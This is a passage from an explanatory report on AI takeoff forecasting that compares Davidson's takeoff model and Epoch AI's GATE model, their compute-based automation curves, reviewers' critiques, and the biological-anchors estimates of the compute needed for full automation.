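| 50% | 2 | 8 |
| 75% | 4 | 64 |

The exponent depends on how strongly the unautomated tasks hold back the others. With σ = 0.5 it would be 2 instead of 3.

The same arithmetic applies to research. Automating half of all research tasks at least doubles the research done in a year. Progress doesn't stay twice as fast, because later discoveries are harder to make.

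These limits leave out physical capital, such as machines and buildings. In the full model, capital performs a fixed share of tasks that neither people nor AI can take over. Davidson guesses that if AI did every cognitive task in unlimited amounts but the capital stock stayed the same, world output would rise only about sixfold. The world economy therefore can't reach the eightfold and 64-fold maxima in the table until capital grows too. Hardware research is less constrained and could speed up about a hundredfold. In software research, the compute available for experiments takes the place of capital.

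### From eight years to three

The simplest estimate of the time from 20% to 100% divides the gap in effective compute by its yearly growth. Human investment alone would raise effective compute by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year while developers can still shift more of the world's chips to the largest training run, and by about 0.4 a year after that. Davidson uses an average of 0.5, so a gap of four orders of magnitude would take eight years.

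A fuller simulation of human investment includes bottlenecks that this division ignores, which lengthens the period to about 12 years. Letting AI contribute to research and output then shortens it to about five years, the model's result with its best-guess inputs. Automation therefore makes the move from 20% to 100% of tasks roughly 2.5 times as fast.

The speed-up varies a good deal between scenarios. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, a scenario with low requirements for full automation takes 16.5 years without AI's help and 3.7 years with it, a factor of 4.5. With conservative assumptions throughout, AI's help shortens the period from 46.5 years to 27, a factor of 1.7.

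The last step is a Monte Carlo analysis, which runs the model many times with randomly drawn inputs. Epoch AI wrote the model's code and ran the simulations. Its *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* introduces a website where visitors can enter their own values. The main analysis uses 10,000 draws and discards combinations of inputs under which AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research. This often rules out wide gaps when full automation requires relatively little compute, so the median gap falls from 4 to 3.3 orders of magnitude and the median period falls to about four years. Including the possibility that research is much easier to automate than the rest of the economy shortens the median period to about three years.

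| Percentile | General economy (years) | AI research tasks (years) | Davidson's own view, general economy (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| 20th | 1.2 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| 50th | 2.9 | 4.3 | 3 |
| 80th | 7.6 | 9.6 | 10 |
| 90th | 12.5 | 14.6 | 20 |

All the figures assume that full automation happens by 2100. The period for research tasks is longer because it starts earlier. If research is easy to automate, AI reaches 20% of research tasks well before it reaches 20% of tasks in the whole economy, and at that earlier date there is still little AI labour to speed up progress.

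In the last column of the table, Davidson adjusts for what the model leaves out. He adds about ten percentage points to the probability that the period lasts less than a year, because a sudden jump in capabilities could carry AI across even a wide gap within months. He lengthens the other outcomes by about 30% to account for delays in deploying AI and moving workers to other tasks. The median hardly changes, but the range between the 10th and 90th percentiles grows from roughly 12 years to 20.

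The median date of full automation in the Monte Carlo analysis is 2043, with a 10th percentile of 2029 and a 90th percentile of 2100 or later. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives slightly different medians, 2045 for the date and 3.6 years for the period from 20% to 100% of tasks, but these differences are trivial compared with that spread. The compute needed for full automation matters more than any other input. When Davidson lowered its median to about 10^31 FLOP, the median date became 2033 and the median period became 1.7 years. He ranked the effective FLOP gap as the second most important input.

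### Why a wider gap brings full automation forward

In Davidson's model, a wider gap between the compute requirements for 20% and 100% automation brings full automation sooner if the requirement for full automation stays the same. Suppose this requirement is 10^36 effective FLOP and the gap widens from four to six orders of magnitude. The 20% threshold then falls from 10^32 to 10^30. Developers reach it years earlier, and AI starts to speed up research and attract investment while the hardest tasks are still far from being automated. The transition takes longer but begins so much sooner that it also ends sooner. Narrowing the gap enough to shorten the transition by two years delays full automation by about three.

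Part of this effect occurs because the rule that generates the curve stretches the range below 20% along with the range above it. In this example, the 6% threshold that triggers the investment boom therefore drops even further than the 20% threshold, to about 1/450 of its original level.

Critics object that, under this rule, making the hardest tasks harder can bring the simulated investment boom forward. Suppose a forecaster raises the requirement for the hardest tasks from 10^36 to 10^39 effective FLOP but still believes that 20% of tasks need 10^32. The gap widens from four orders of magnitude to seven, so the steps are longer and the 6% threshold falls to about a tenth of its former level, even though nothing about the easy tasks has changed. The boom then arrives about two and a half years earlier.

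An alternative version of the code sets every threshold below 20% to a fixed fraction of the 20% threshold. The boom then stays where it was, and the transition in this example takes 11 years instead of 8.6.

The original rule has some justification, since tasks that lie close together above the 20% mark may well lie close together below it. But this supports only some link between the two ranges, not the fixed ratio, which Davidson adopted for flexibility and against his own best guess. The model's dates for early automation are therefore less reliable than its estimate of how long the transition lasts, which the alternative code changes by less than a third.

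A second objection is that, although widening the gap alone brings full automation forward, whatever makes the gap wide in the real world may change other inputs too. If AI is hard to fit into existing work, for example, the remaining human tasks may also hold research back more, and extra inference may be a poorer substitute for training. With a gap of seven orders of magnitude, a ρ of −1.25 for research and no trade-off between training and inference, full automation comes later than in the best-guess scenario, even though its requirement is still 10^36. People who expect a slow transition therefore can't conclude that it will end sooner.

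New kinds of work are harder to accommodate because the model has a fixed list of tasks. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson suggests that users who expect important new tasks should lower ρ and include those tasks when they estimate the compute needed for full automation. That estimate then depends on which tasks will exist when full automation arrives, so users would need a view of the arrival date to choose an input to the model that is supposed to calculate it.

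### How the inputs have fared since 2023

Compute and algorithms have both improved faster than Davidson's model assumed, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group writes that the model predicted AGI in 2040 with Davidson's original settings, and that its median moves to the late 2020s or early 2030s with newer data on compute and algorithms. The 2040 date is close to the result of Davidson's best-guess scenario, which is 2044 without the trade-off between training and inference and about five years earlier with it.

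Software accounts for much of the difference. Most measurements available to Davidson suggested that algorithms doubled in efficiency every one to two years, but he assumed 2.5 years to be cautious. At that rate, software alone would take 33 years to cross a gap of four orders of magnitude. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates a sixfold improvement each year, which would shorten that to about five years.

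If effective compute grows about twelvefold a year instead of 2.5-fold, full automation in the model moves from 2040 to late 2034. With growth still at 2.5-fold, the date moves to 2032 if the AI systems of late 2024, at roughly 10^27 effective FLOP, are assumed to have been able to automate 2.5% of AI research tasks already. Keeping the width of the curve the same, this assumption lowers the requirement for full automation from 10^36 to about 2 × 10^32 effective FLOP. Both changes together give late 2028.

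The faster growth of compute is the better supported of these two changes, because researchers can estimate it from chips, spending and benchmark results. The 2.5% is a guess, and it conflicts with Davidson's original curve, on which AI can't automate any of the economy's tasks below 10^30 effective FLOP. If the guess is right, that curve starts about three orders of magnitude too high for research. Even without the guess, the faster growth alone puts the model's date in the 2030s.

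The assumption about investors also looks too cautious. In the model, they start investing much more once AI can automate 6% of tasks, which are worth about $3 trillion a year. Frontier AI companies had a combined revenue of only about $20 billion in late 2025, according to the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, yet training compute had already grown faster than Davidson expected. Investors seem to have responded to what they thought AI would be able to do, long before its revenue came close to $3 trillion.

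Faster growth moves the world along the curve more quickly, but it isn't evidence of whether 10^32 effective FLOP is enough for 20% of tasks. The AI Futures Project keeps the idea of a compute requirement for AGI but no longer derives it from comparisons with the human brain. The group argues that benchmark trends had become better evidence by 2025, so its model extrapolates the time horizons that METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures on coding tasks.

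## Simulation: Epoch AI's GATE model and its log-linear curve

*GATE* keeps Davidson's effective FLOP gap but replaces his curve with a straight line in the logarithm of compute. In *GATE*, a social planner (an imaginary decision-maker) divides world output each year between consumption, ordinary capital, chips and research to maximise people's lifetime well-being. Davidson's investors recognise AI's potential once it can automate 6% of tasks, whereas the planner, by default, knows the whole automation function in advance, so the function's shape affects spending years before AI can take on any new task.

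### The function and its three parameters

The automation function has three pieces:

f(C) = f_init, if C ≤ T/10^Δ

f(C) = f_init + (1 − f_init) × [log C − log(T/10^Δ)] / Δ, if T/10^Δ < C ≤ T

f(C) = 1, if C > T

C is the effective compute of the largest training run, adjusted upwards for what extra inference can add. The initial share f_init is the share of tasks AI can automate when the simulation starts in 2025. T is the full-automation requirement, Δ is the effective FLOP gap in orders of magnitude, and the logarithms are to base 10. Below the threshold T/10^Δ, more compute doesn't increase the share of tasks AI can automate. Between the threshold and T, every tenfold increase in C adds the same number of percentage points to that share.

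Users of the online version set Δ through a gap fraction, which is Δ divided by the number of orders of magnitude between the largest training run at the start of 2025 and T. Epoch AI puts that run at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, its estimate for Google DeepMind's Gemini Ultra.

| Parameter | Default | Permitted range |
|---|---|---|
| Full-automation requirement T (effective FLOP) | 10^36.5 | 10^33 to 10^41 |
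| Initial share f_init | 10% | 5% to 20% |
| Gap fraction | 0.55 | 0.4 to 0.8 |

The value of T comes from comparisons with the human brain and evolution, and the initial share comes mainly from the fraction of world output that goes to computing. Epoch AI says it has only weak evidence for the gap fraction. Its argument starts from studies' forecasts of substantial automation within a decade. Epoch AI estimates that, on current trends, compute will grow by five orders of magnitude in that time, to about 10^30.5 FLOP. If new automation begins there, six of the roughly eleven orders of magnitude between current compute and T remain, which gives a gap fraction of 0.55.

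The low end of the range, 0.4, reflects the view of some AI researchers that capabilities could rise quickly. If two orders of magnitude more compute took AI from automating an insignificant share of tasks to half of them, four would take it to all of them, and 4/11 is about 0.4. The high end assumes that automation starts after only two more orders of magnitude, which leaves nine of the eleven, or about 0.8.

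The default may understate progress. If the five orders of magnitude refer to physical compute alone, a decade of software improvement at the model's starting rate of 70% a year would add another 2.3. New automation would then begin at about 10^33 effective FLOP, and the gap fraction would be 0.32, outside the permitted range.

Epoch AI chose the straight line because it is easy to work with, and notes in *GATE* that the model can run with any other function. The argument for the gap fraction has no bearing on whether the middle of the curve is straight.

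### The default case in numbers

The starting run of 5 × 10^25 is 10^25.7, so T is 10.8 orders of magnitude higher. The gap between the threshold and T is 55% of that distance, or 5.9 orders of magnitude, which puts the threshold at 10^30.6. From the threshold to T, the automatable share rises from 10% to 100%, or about 15 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute. At 10^33, 2.4 orders of magnitude above the threshold, AI can automate 47% of tasks.

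A gap fraction of 0.4 raises the threshold to 10^32.2 and steepens the line to 21 points per order of magnitude. A gap fraction of 0.8 lowers the threshold to 10^27.9 and flattens the line to 10 points per order of magnitude.

| Effective compute (FLOP), adjusted for inference | Gap fraction 0.4 | Gap fraction 0.55 | Gap fraction 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^28 | 10% | 10% | 11% |
| 10^30 | 10% | 10% | 32% |
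| 10^31 | 10% | 17% | 43% |
| 10^32 | 10% | 32% | 53% |
| 10^33 | 27% | 47% | 64% |
| 10^34 | 48% | 62% | 74% |
| 10^35 | 69% | 77% | 84% |
| 10^36 | 90% | 92% | 95% |
| 10^36.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The three lines meet at T and differ most around 10^32, where the result ranges from 10% to 53% across the permitted values of the gap fraction. The initial share matters much less. With the default gap fraction, raising the initial share from 5% to 20% moves the result at 10^33 only from 44% to 53%.

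T has the largest effect. At 10^33 effective FLOP, a T of 10^41 gives an automatable share of 14%, and a T of 10^33 gives 100%. Because Δ is a fraction of the distance to T, each extra order of magnitude in T raises the threshold by 0.45 orders of magnitude and widens the gap by 0.55. Someone who thinks the hardest tasks need 10^39 effective FLOP, but hasn't changed their view of the easy ones, would also have to raise Δ to 0.63 to keep the threshold where it was. In Davidson's rule, raising the requirement for the hardest tasks also shifts the requirement for the easy ones, but lowers it instead of raising it.

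### Inference as a substitute for training

Since extra inference can partly make up for a smaller training run, *GATE* applies a multiplier to training compute:

adjusted compute = training compute × ι_max^(1/m)

Here ι_max is the largest factor by which inference can usefully grow, and m is the number of orders of magnitude of inference that replace one order of magnitude of training. By default, ι_max is 10^5 and m is 2, so inference can replace at most 2.5 orders of magnitude of training, a factor of about 316.

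Both values come from an earlier Epoch AI analysis by Villalobos and Atkinson (2023). They found that developers can trade two to six orders of magnitude of extra inference compute for a smaller training run, depending on the task. Epoch AI takes four as the central figure. It adds one more order of magnitude because developers can also train a system for longer than usual so that it needs less compute to run, and GATE measures extra inference from that minimum.

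The multiplier makes every date in the simulation earlier. The first new tasks need 10^30.6 of adjusted compute, but a training run of 10^28.1, about 230 times the starting run, is enough if inference supplies the rest. If effective compute grew twelvefold a year, as in the faster variant of Davidson's model, developers would reach that training run in a little over two years, compared with four and a half without the multiplier. Full automation likewise needs a training run of only 10^34. Over the permitted ranges of ι_max and m, inference contributes anywhere from less than one order of magnitude to seven.

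This extra inference adds to running costs. The compute needed to match one human worker for a year on task i is

R(i) = max(1, f⁻¹(i)/C_T)^m × 10^(γ₀ + γ₁ × i)

where i runs from 0 for the easiest task to 1 for the hardest, C_T is the training run before any adjustment, and f⁻¹(i) is the training compute at which AI can do the task without extra inference. The second factor is the minimum running cost. By default it rises from 10^15 FLOP a year for the easiest task to 10^24 for the hardest.

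Epoch AI bases the lower figure on an early success of automation, reading printed or handwritten characters. A neural network from the 1990s needed around a million FLOP per character, so reading 20 characters a second would take about 6 × 10^14 FLOP a year. The upper figure starts from an estimate that the human brain does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP per second, or 3 × 10^22 a year. Epoch AI raises this by one to two orders of magnitude because the brain is so efficient.

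The first factor in the formula penalizes tasks that the training run can't reach on its own. By default, a task in the middle of the range (i = 0.5) needs a training run of 10^33.2 FLOP and at least 10^19.5 FLOP a year to run. Suppose the planner allocates 10^28 FLOP a year to it, the model's entire initial supply of inference compute.

| Training run (effective FLOP) | Penalty | Running cost of one digital worker (FLOP a year) | Digital workers |
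|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10^30.7 | cannot do the task | none | 0 |
| 10^30.7 | 100,000 | 10^24.5 | 3,200 |
| 10^31.2 | 10,000 | 10^23.5 | 32,000 |
| 10^32.2 | 100 | 10^21.5 | 3.2 million |
| 10^33.2 and above | 1 | 10^19.5 | 320 million |

Each tenfold increase in training compute cuts the compute needed to run a recently automated task by a factor of 100, until the penalty disappears. The planner therefore has two reasons to train larger systems: they can do more tasks, and they need less compute to run recently automated ones. But compute used for training can't also run digital workers.

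The formula also shows that f can include tasks firms would not pay to automate. A training run of 10^34 FLOP brings the automatable share to 100%, but a single digital worker on the hardest task would then use 10^29 FLOP a year, ten times the model's entire initial compute supply. Davidson's "readily automate" standard requires that organisations could profit from automating the task. In *GATE*, f includes every task AI can do using compute up to the maximum multiplier, and the planner decides separately whether a task is worth automating.

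For easy tasks, GATE's runtime compute requirements are far below those in Davidson's model. For the task at the 20% mark, GATE's minimum is about 2 × 10^9 FLOP per second, while Davidson's model needs 10^15 with 2020 algorithms. Even if algorithms have improved tenfold since then, the two differ by a factor of about 50,000. For the hardest tasks, the two models' requirements are roughly the same. Under GATE's figures, one H100 chip could supply about half a million digital workers for a task at the 20% mark, but one worker on the hardest task would need about 30 chips. Because the tasks complement each other, the abundance of digital workers for easy tasks adds little to output.

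### Investors who doubt that AI can do everything

In the standard version, the planner knows for certain that AI will eventually do every task. An optional add-on replaces this certainty with a list of possible automation functions, five by default, and a probability for each. The functions all follow the same line at first, but each levels off at a different maximum share of tasks. Once the automatable share exceeds a function's maximum, the planner discards that function and revises the probabilities of the others. Uncertainty about the maximum makes the planner invest in AI more cautiously.

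In an example from Epoch AI's documentation, investors start with a 50% chance that AI can automate at most half of all tasks, a 30% chance that the ceiling is 80%, and a 20% chance that full automation is possible. With the default line, they learn nothing more about the ceiling until compute passes 10^33.2, where the share exceeds half. They become certain that full automation is possible only after compute passes 10^35.2.

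The documentation and the paper give different results for the first revision. The documentation divides the discarded 50% equally between the two remaining possibilities, which gives 55% and 45%. The equation in *GATE* follows the usual rule of probability and scales up the remaining beliefs in proportion, which gives 60% and 40%. The difference is small here but can be larger with other starting beliefs. If investors had started with 50%, 45% and 5%, an equal split would leave a 30% belief in full automation, while the usual rule would leave 10%.

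The larger weakness is that the simulated investors know T, the threshold and the slope exactly, and are unsure only about the ceiling. Epoch AI's reason is that these investors observe the automatable share without error, so they would immediately reject any line with the wrong slope. Real investors have no such measurement. People today can disagree about T by several orders of magnitude, and no observation so far has settled the matter.

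The true function is always the one with the highest ceiling on the list, so investors can underestimate but never overestimate how far automation will go. A user who thinks AI will never do more than 80% of tasks can model this by assigning a probability of one to an 80% ceiling, but then investors know the limit from the start. The add-on therefore can't simulate investors spending heavily on full automation and later discovering that it is out of reach.

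### Loose ends in the definition

The specification of the automation function is inconsistent in several places. The documentation settles one of them.

The appendix to *GATE* gives the gap fraction as 0.52 in the heading of its explanation, but as 0.55 in the table of defaults and at the end of the derivation. Epoch AI's documentation uses 0.55 throughout. The discrepancy is minor, since using 0.52 would lower the share of tasks AI can automate at 10^33 by three percentage points.

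A second inconsistency is where the gap begins. In the equation for f, it begins at the threshold, where the share is still 10%. In the formula for the gap fraction, which follows Davidson, it begins where AI can automate 20%. The documentation defines the gap in words as starting at the threshold, but then gives the formula with 20%. If the default gap of 5.9 orders of magnitude covered only the climb from 20% to 100%, the line would be flatter and would have to start earlier, at 10^29.8. The two definitions agree only if the initial share is 20%, the top of its range.

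The adjustment for inference causes another problem. Epoch AI says the gap refers to compute after this adjustment, but the gap fraction multiplies a distance measured from the unadjusted starting run. After adjustment, that run counts as 10^28.2. With a gap fraction of 0.8, this is above the threshold of 10^27.9, so the simulation would start with a share of 13% or 14% rather than the "initial" 10%. Measuring the distance from the adjusted run instead would raise the default threshold from 10^30.6 to 10^31.9.

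The base year is the most serious of these problems. *GATE* sets software efficiency to 1 at the start of 2025, so an effective FLOP is one FLOP with that year's algorithms. But the default for T comes from a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, which states the requirement in terms of 2020 algorithms. Neither the paper nor the documentation converts it. At the model's own rate of 70% a year, five years of software progress amount to 1.15 orders of magnitude, so converting T would lower it to about 10^35.3. At the sixfold yearly rate Epoch AI later estimated, T would fall to about 10^32.6, below the lowest value users can enter.

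| Reading of the specification | New automation begins at | Share at 10^33 |
|---|---|---|
| Equation as printed, gap fraction 0.55 | 10^30.6 | 47% |
| Gap fraction 0.52 | 10^30.9 | 44% |
| Gap measured from 20% | 10^29.8 | 53% |
| Starting run adjusted for inference | 10^31.9 | 31% |
| T converted to 2025 algorithms at 70% a year | 10^30.0 | 60% |

Each of these differences is smaller than the uncertainty about T, which the model allows to range over eight orders of magnitude. But because of that uncertainty, T could be too high or too low, whereas a missing conversion always makes T too high and so makes the model predict automation too late. Users can correct for the missing conversion by entering a lower T.

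### Outside reviews and Epoch AI's answers

The sharpest criticism of the curve is that nothing supports its shape. The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin (2025) made it in *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, an episode of their podcast. They misread the function as a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, and the gap fraction as the position of its steepest point. The function consists of straight pieces with a corner at each end and has no single steepest point, but their objection still applies. Epoch AI defends the general idea that more compute automates more tasks, but gives no evidence that the hundredfold increase in compute before T automates as much as the hundredfold increase after the threshold.

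Benzell and Fradkin also tried a gap fraction of 0.4 in the online model and found that the surge in economic growth came a year later. Fradkin found it suspicious that the results depend so much on a number about which "no one has a clue". The delay follows from the equation, since narrowing the gap while keeping T the same postpones the first new automation by 1.6 orders of magnitude. His complaint about the lack of evidence is fair. Epoch AI itself names the gap fraction, T, and the returns to hardware and software research as the parameters that matter most, but its documentation still lists a sensitivity analysis as future work.

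Benzell also said he had no idea where the 10% initial share came from. The paper explains that this value makes the model's spending on computing match the real figure. The 10% is therefore more an adjustment to the model than a count of tasks AI could do in 2025.

The function also covers every kind of work, including mining and cleaning. In the model, software can replace people at physical tasks if there is enough compute, so AI reaches 100% without robots. Benzell and Fradkin see this as a reason to expect much slower automation, since replacing today's machines with robots would take years even with perfect software. In its announcement of *GATE*, Epoch AI acknowledges that AI would probably need extra equipment and that the assumption makes some results unrealistic. It did not distinguish physical from cognitive work because it found no good measurements of what physical tasks are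 worth or of how robots would perform them.

Fradkin also objects that having enough compute to train a system that can do every job doesn't guarantee that anyone knows how to train it, a problem that applies to any automation function. Davidson's definition of the requirement partly allows for this by assuming that developers have had two to five years to experiment with that much compute, whereas in *GATE* the automatable share rises as soon as compute does.

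The model also treats the world's training compute as a single, continuously growing run. Epoch AI argues that this does little harm, because compute grows so fast that the most recent additions make up most of the total, and because a few large laboratories do most of the training. Benzell replied that those laboratories duplicate one another's work and that he would divide the compute total by five. On the default line, that would lower the automatable share by about 11 percentage points at any given total between the threshold and T. If compute grew twelvefold a year, automation would be delayed by about eight months. Benzell guessed that the delay might be no more than a year.

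Epoch AI also sought reviews before publication and has posted one by the economist Ben Golub. He recommended publishing the paper but wanted a clearer account of the trade-off between training and inference. He pointed out that developers usually charge the most per unit of text for their largest models, whereas in the formula for running costs, a larger training run never makes a task more expensive. Both can be true if a larger model needs fewer steps to finish the job, or if developers use it to train a smaller one, but Golub asked Epoch AI to explain the mechanism. In the published paper, Epoch AI says only that it ignores cases in which a smaller model would be cheaper for a simple task, and that it expects the effect to be modest.

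Golub was also concerned that the model fixes both the degree to which people and AI complement each other and the list of tasks. AI that now assists experienced workers might later supervise or replace them, and new tasks might appear. Golub's example of a new task is taking part in medical trials of drugs that AI has developed. If enough new work appeared, the automatable share could fall while compute was still rising, which the function rules out. Epoch AI lists the fixed set of tasks among the model's limitations and gives computational complexity as one reason for it. It also notes that economic incentives in the model can affect when tasks are automated but not in what order.

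Some automation may also not replace any labour. Fradkin said that without transcription software, the two would probably not publish a transcript of the podcast. Counting the transcript as an automated task would raise the automatable share, even though nobody works fewer hours. The model starts with human labour spread evenly over all tasks, so it leaves out work that exists only because a machine does it cheaply.

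Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, criticized the model from the other side after reviewing the paper for about three hours and skimming parts of it. His main complaint was that the model in effect ignores AI that is faster or better than people. The automation function stops at 100%, and after that more training is useless in the model. Epoch AI acknowledges in the documentation that the model's training compute drops to zero after full automation, although in reality larger systems might do valuable work that no person can. It advises users not to rely on the model near or beyond that point.

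The same limit affects the period before full automation. Davidson's model has a separate curve for research tasks, and each AI researcher does the work of about 60 people. In *GATE*, progress in chips and algorithms depends on how much money goes into research, whatever AI can do by then. Automation still speeds up research by making the economy richer, but not by supplying better researchers. This helps explain why Greenblatt, who mainly disputed how quickly AI could improve, found even the model's 95th-percentile scenario much slower than his own median expectation. Benzell and Fradkin thought the default far too fast, mainly because they doubted the economy could respond so quickly.

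Greenblatt also asked whether including inference makes any difference. Without it, a user could get the same curve for the automatable share by lowering T and the threshold by 2.5 orders of magnitude. Including inference does change the costs, because tasks that depend on extra inference start out up to 100,000 times as expensive as they will eventually be. Benzell and Fradkin liked how the model counts digital workers, and one of them called it perhaps the most sophisticated treatment of AI workers he had seen. They also questioned whether running costs estimated from current systems can be extrapolated to the future.

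One limitation that Epoch AI lists concerns the upper half of the curve. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) found that the time chips need to exchange data could severely restrict training runs beyond about 10^28 to 10^31 FLOP. This limit applies to physical FLOP, so better algorithms help. Under GATE's default settings, software can improve by at most a factor of 10^4, and inference can contribute another factor of 10^2.5. Even with both at their maximum, full automation would take a training run of 10^30 physical FLOP, which is inside the range where the restriction could apply. The function doesn't include this restriction, so each further tenfold increase in compute still adds 15 percentage points.

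## Analogy and judgement: setting the compute needed for full automation

Davidson's model and *GATE* both put the full-automation requirement T at or just above 10^36 effective FLOP, and take it from a 2020 report that compares machine learning with the human brain and its evolution. T can't be measured because nobody has trained a system that can do every task. The effective FLOP gap is estimated from similar comparisons and a good deal of personal judgement.

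### From the brain's speed to a training requirement

The reasoning starts with how fast a computer would have to run to match a brain. For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods of estimating that speed. In his summary for Open Philanthropy, he concludes that it is more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP per second is enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does.

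That figure is for the compute needed to run a mind, which is far less than the compute needed to train one. A machine of that speed would take 10^21 seconds, or about 32 trillion years, to perform 10^36 FLOP. Most of T therefore comes from assumptions about how inefficiently machines learn.

Ajeya Cotra supplied those assumptions in the 2020 report. She asked how much compute it would take, with 2020 algorithms, to train "transformative AI", meaning a system that changes the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. She gave six answers, known as biological anchors, and weighted them by plausibility. Epoch AI lists the medians and weights in its summary of the report:

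| Anchor | What it assumes | Median (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes about as much compute as a brain uses from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network gets useful feedback within 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | The network has as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Feedback takes between 17 minutes and 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
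| Long horizon | Feedback takes between 12 days and 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | Training takes as much compute as all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of them | Training takes more than the anchors suggest | none | 10% |

The lifetime anchor is the easiest to check. Thirty-two years is about a billion seconds, so a brain running at 10^15 FLOP per second performs about 10^24 FLOP in that time. Cotra's median is ten thousand times higher, partly because engineered devices are usually less efficient than natural ones. Another reason is that a requirement near 10^24 would have given systems like AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft and took about 2 × 10^23 FLOP to train, a good chance of being transformative. For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that about 10^21 ancestors were alive at any time and that each computed, on average, as much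 as a nematode worm.

The three horizon anchors carry 65% of the weight. They assume a network that performs about as many FLOP per "subjective second" as the brain, where a subjective second is the time the network takes to process as much data as a person can in one second. The requirement is then

training compute = FLOP per subjective second × subjective seconds per data point × number of data points

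The middle factor, the horizon length, is how much data the system has to process before the training algorithm can tell whether a change to the parameters helped. This is almost immediate when the task is guessing the next word of a text, but might take a year when the task is running a business. All else equal, a horizon a thousand times longer requires a thousand times as much training compute. Cotra named the horizon length as her largest source of uncertainty.

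Davidson reached the figure of 10^36 by multiplying Cotra's median of about 10^35 by ten, reasoning that AI able to do every cognitive task is harder to build than AI that transforms the world. Cotra's median depends on the weights given to the anchors. The lifetime, short-horizon and genome anchors add up to 30%, and the medium-horizon anchor brings the total to 60%, so the median falls within the medium-horizon anchor. Moving 20 percentage points of weight from the medium-horizon anchor to the short-horizon one would lower the median by more than an order of magnitude, even with no new evidence about brains or computers.

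### Disputes over the anchors

Some people have ridiculed the nematodes. The blogger Scott Alexander replies in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, and that the estimate barely changes if only the most plausible one remains. The medium-horizon anchor alone does give a similar estimate, 3 × 10^34 instead of 10^35. But his reply applies only to the median, because the extreme anchors also determine how wide the distribution is, and therefore how much probability Davidson's model gives to very early and very late dates.

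Alexander also thinks experience has narrowed the range of plausible horizons. By early 2026, METR's tests showed AI systems completing tasks that take people hours, so he considers a horizon of seconds too short. He finds a horizon of years implausibly long because people can split most projects into shorter pieces. However, METR measures the length of tasks a finished system can complete, while Cotra's horizon measures how long feedback takes during training. A system trained on quick feedback may still manage long tasks. If effective training compute grew twelvefold a year from about 10^27 FLOP in late 2024, the systems of early 2026 would be a little above 10^28, more than three orders of magnitude below even the short-horizon anchor. Those systems can already complete tasks that take people hours, which weakens the case for the long-horizon anchor, at least for the software tasks that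 make up most of METR's tests.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, rejected the whole method. He distrusted the anchors and expected some new approach to AI that no multiplier on compute could represent. Alexander replies that no such shift had happened by 2026 and that progress had mostly followed the scaling trends Cotra relied on. The main exception is using much more compute while a system works on an answer, which took off in 2024. Alexander doesn't count this as a new paradigm, though others do. But Yudkowsky was right that Cotra's median date of about 2050 was too late.

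Alexander attributes that date mainly to an underestimate of algorithmic progress. Cotra assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, but the actual figure was about 200%. Because of this and smaller errors, she projected that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold. Cotra had said she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component of her model.

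Alexander cites an updated run of Davidson's model, which gives AGI in about 2030, as evidence that the method otherwise worked. But the update also replaced the anchors' value of T with a much lower one, derived from a guess that AI could already automate 2.5% of AI research tasks in late 2024. The 2030 date is therefore weak evidence for the anchors.

Karnofsky offers a more modest defence in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agrees with most of the criticisms he has heard but still finds the method useful for setting bounds. Evolution produced human intelligence with apparently around 10^41 FLOP and no engineers to guide the search, so a much higher requirement would be surprising. The failures of existing systems set a lower bound. The two bounds are many orders of magnitude apart, and the anchors give little reason to prefer any part of the range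 between them.

Older forecasts based on the brain have held up fairly well, according to the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each predicted AGI for the late 2020s. But Moravec's forecasts show how much the method depends on its assumptions. In 1988 he predicted AGI for 2010, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040.

### Davidson's evidence for the gap

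In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson begins with upper limits on the gap. The largest training run at the time had used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, so if T is 10^36, the gap can't exceed 11.5 orders of magnitude. He also judged that a system trained with 300 times as much compute, about 10^27 FLOP, still couldn't readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, which lowers the limit to 9 orders of magnitude.

Davidson derived a tighter limit from AI's economic value, which was doubling about every two years while the compute used in training runs grew tenfold. If the systems of 2022 could do 1% of tasks, which Davidson thought generous, reaching 20% would take a little over four doublings, or at least four more orders of magnitude of compute. The 20% mark would then lie above 3 × 10^28 FLOP, and the gap to full automation would be at most 7.5 orders of magnitude. Davidson's shorter summary mistakenly gives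 7.5 as the limit that follows from the largest training run alone.

Davidson's direct estimates start with language models. GPT-3 used about 100 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and he estimates that better algorithms added another factor of three, so the total step was about 2.5 orders of magnitude. From his impression of the two models, he guessed that going from AI that can do 20% of language tasks to AI that can do all of them would take two such steps, or 5 orders of magnitude. He lowered this to 4 because developers had since learned to divide compute better between model size and training data, then raised it back to 5 because the economy includes more than language tasks.

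The game of Go gives a much smaller number. Top players are about 2,800 Elo points above intermediate amateurs, and each doubling of training compute raised the rating of DeepMind's Go system by 300 to 700 points. Crossing that range takes four to nine doublings, or roughly 1 to 3 orders of magnitude more compute. But Go is a single game, and the compute gap has to cover very different kinds of work.

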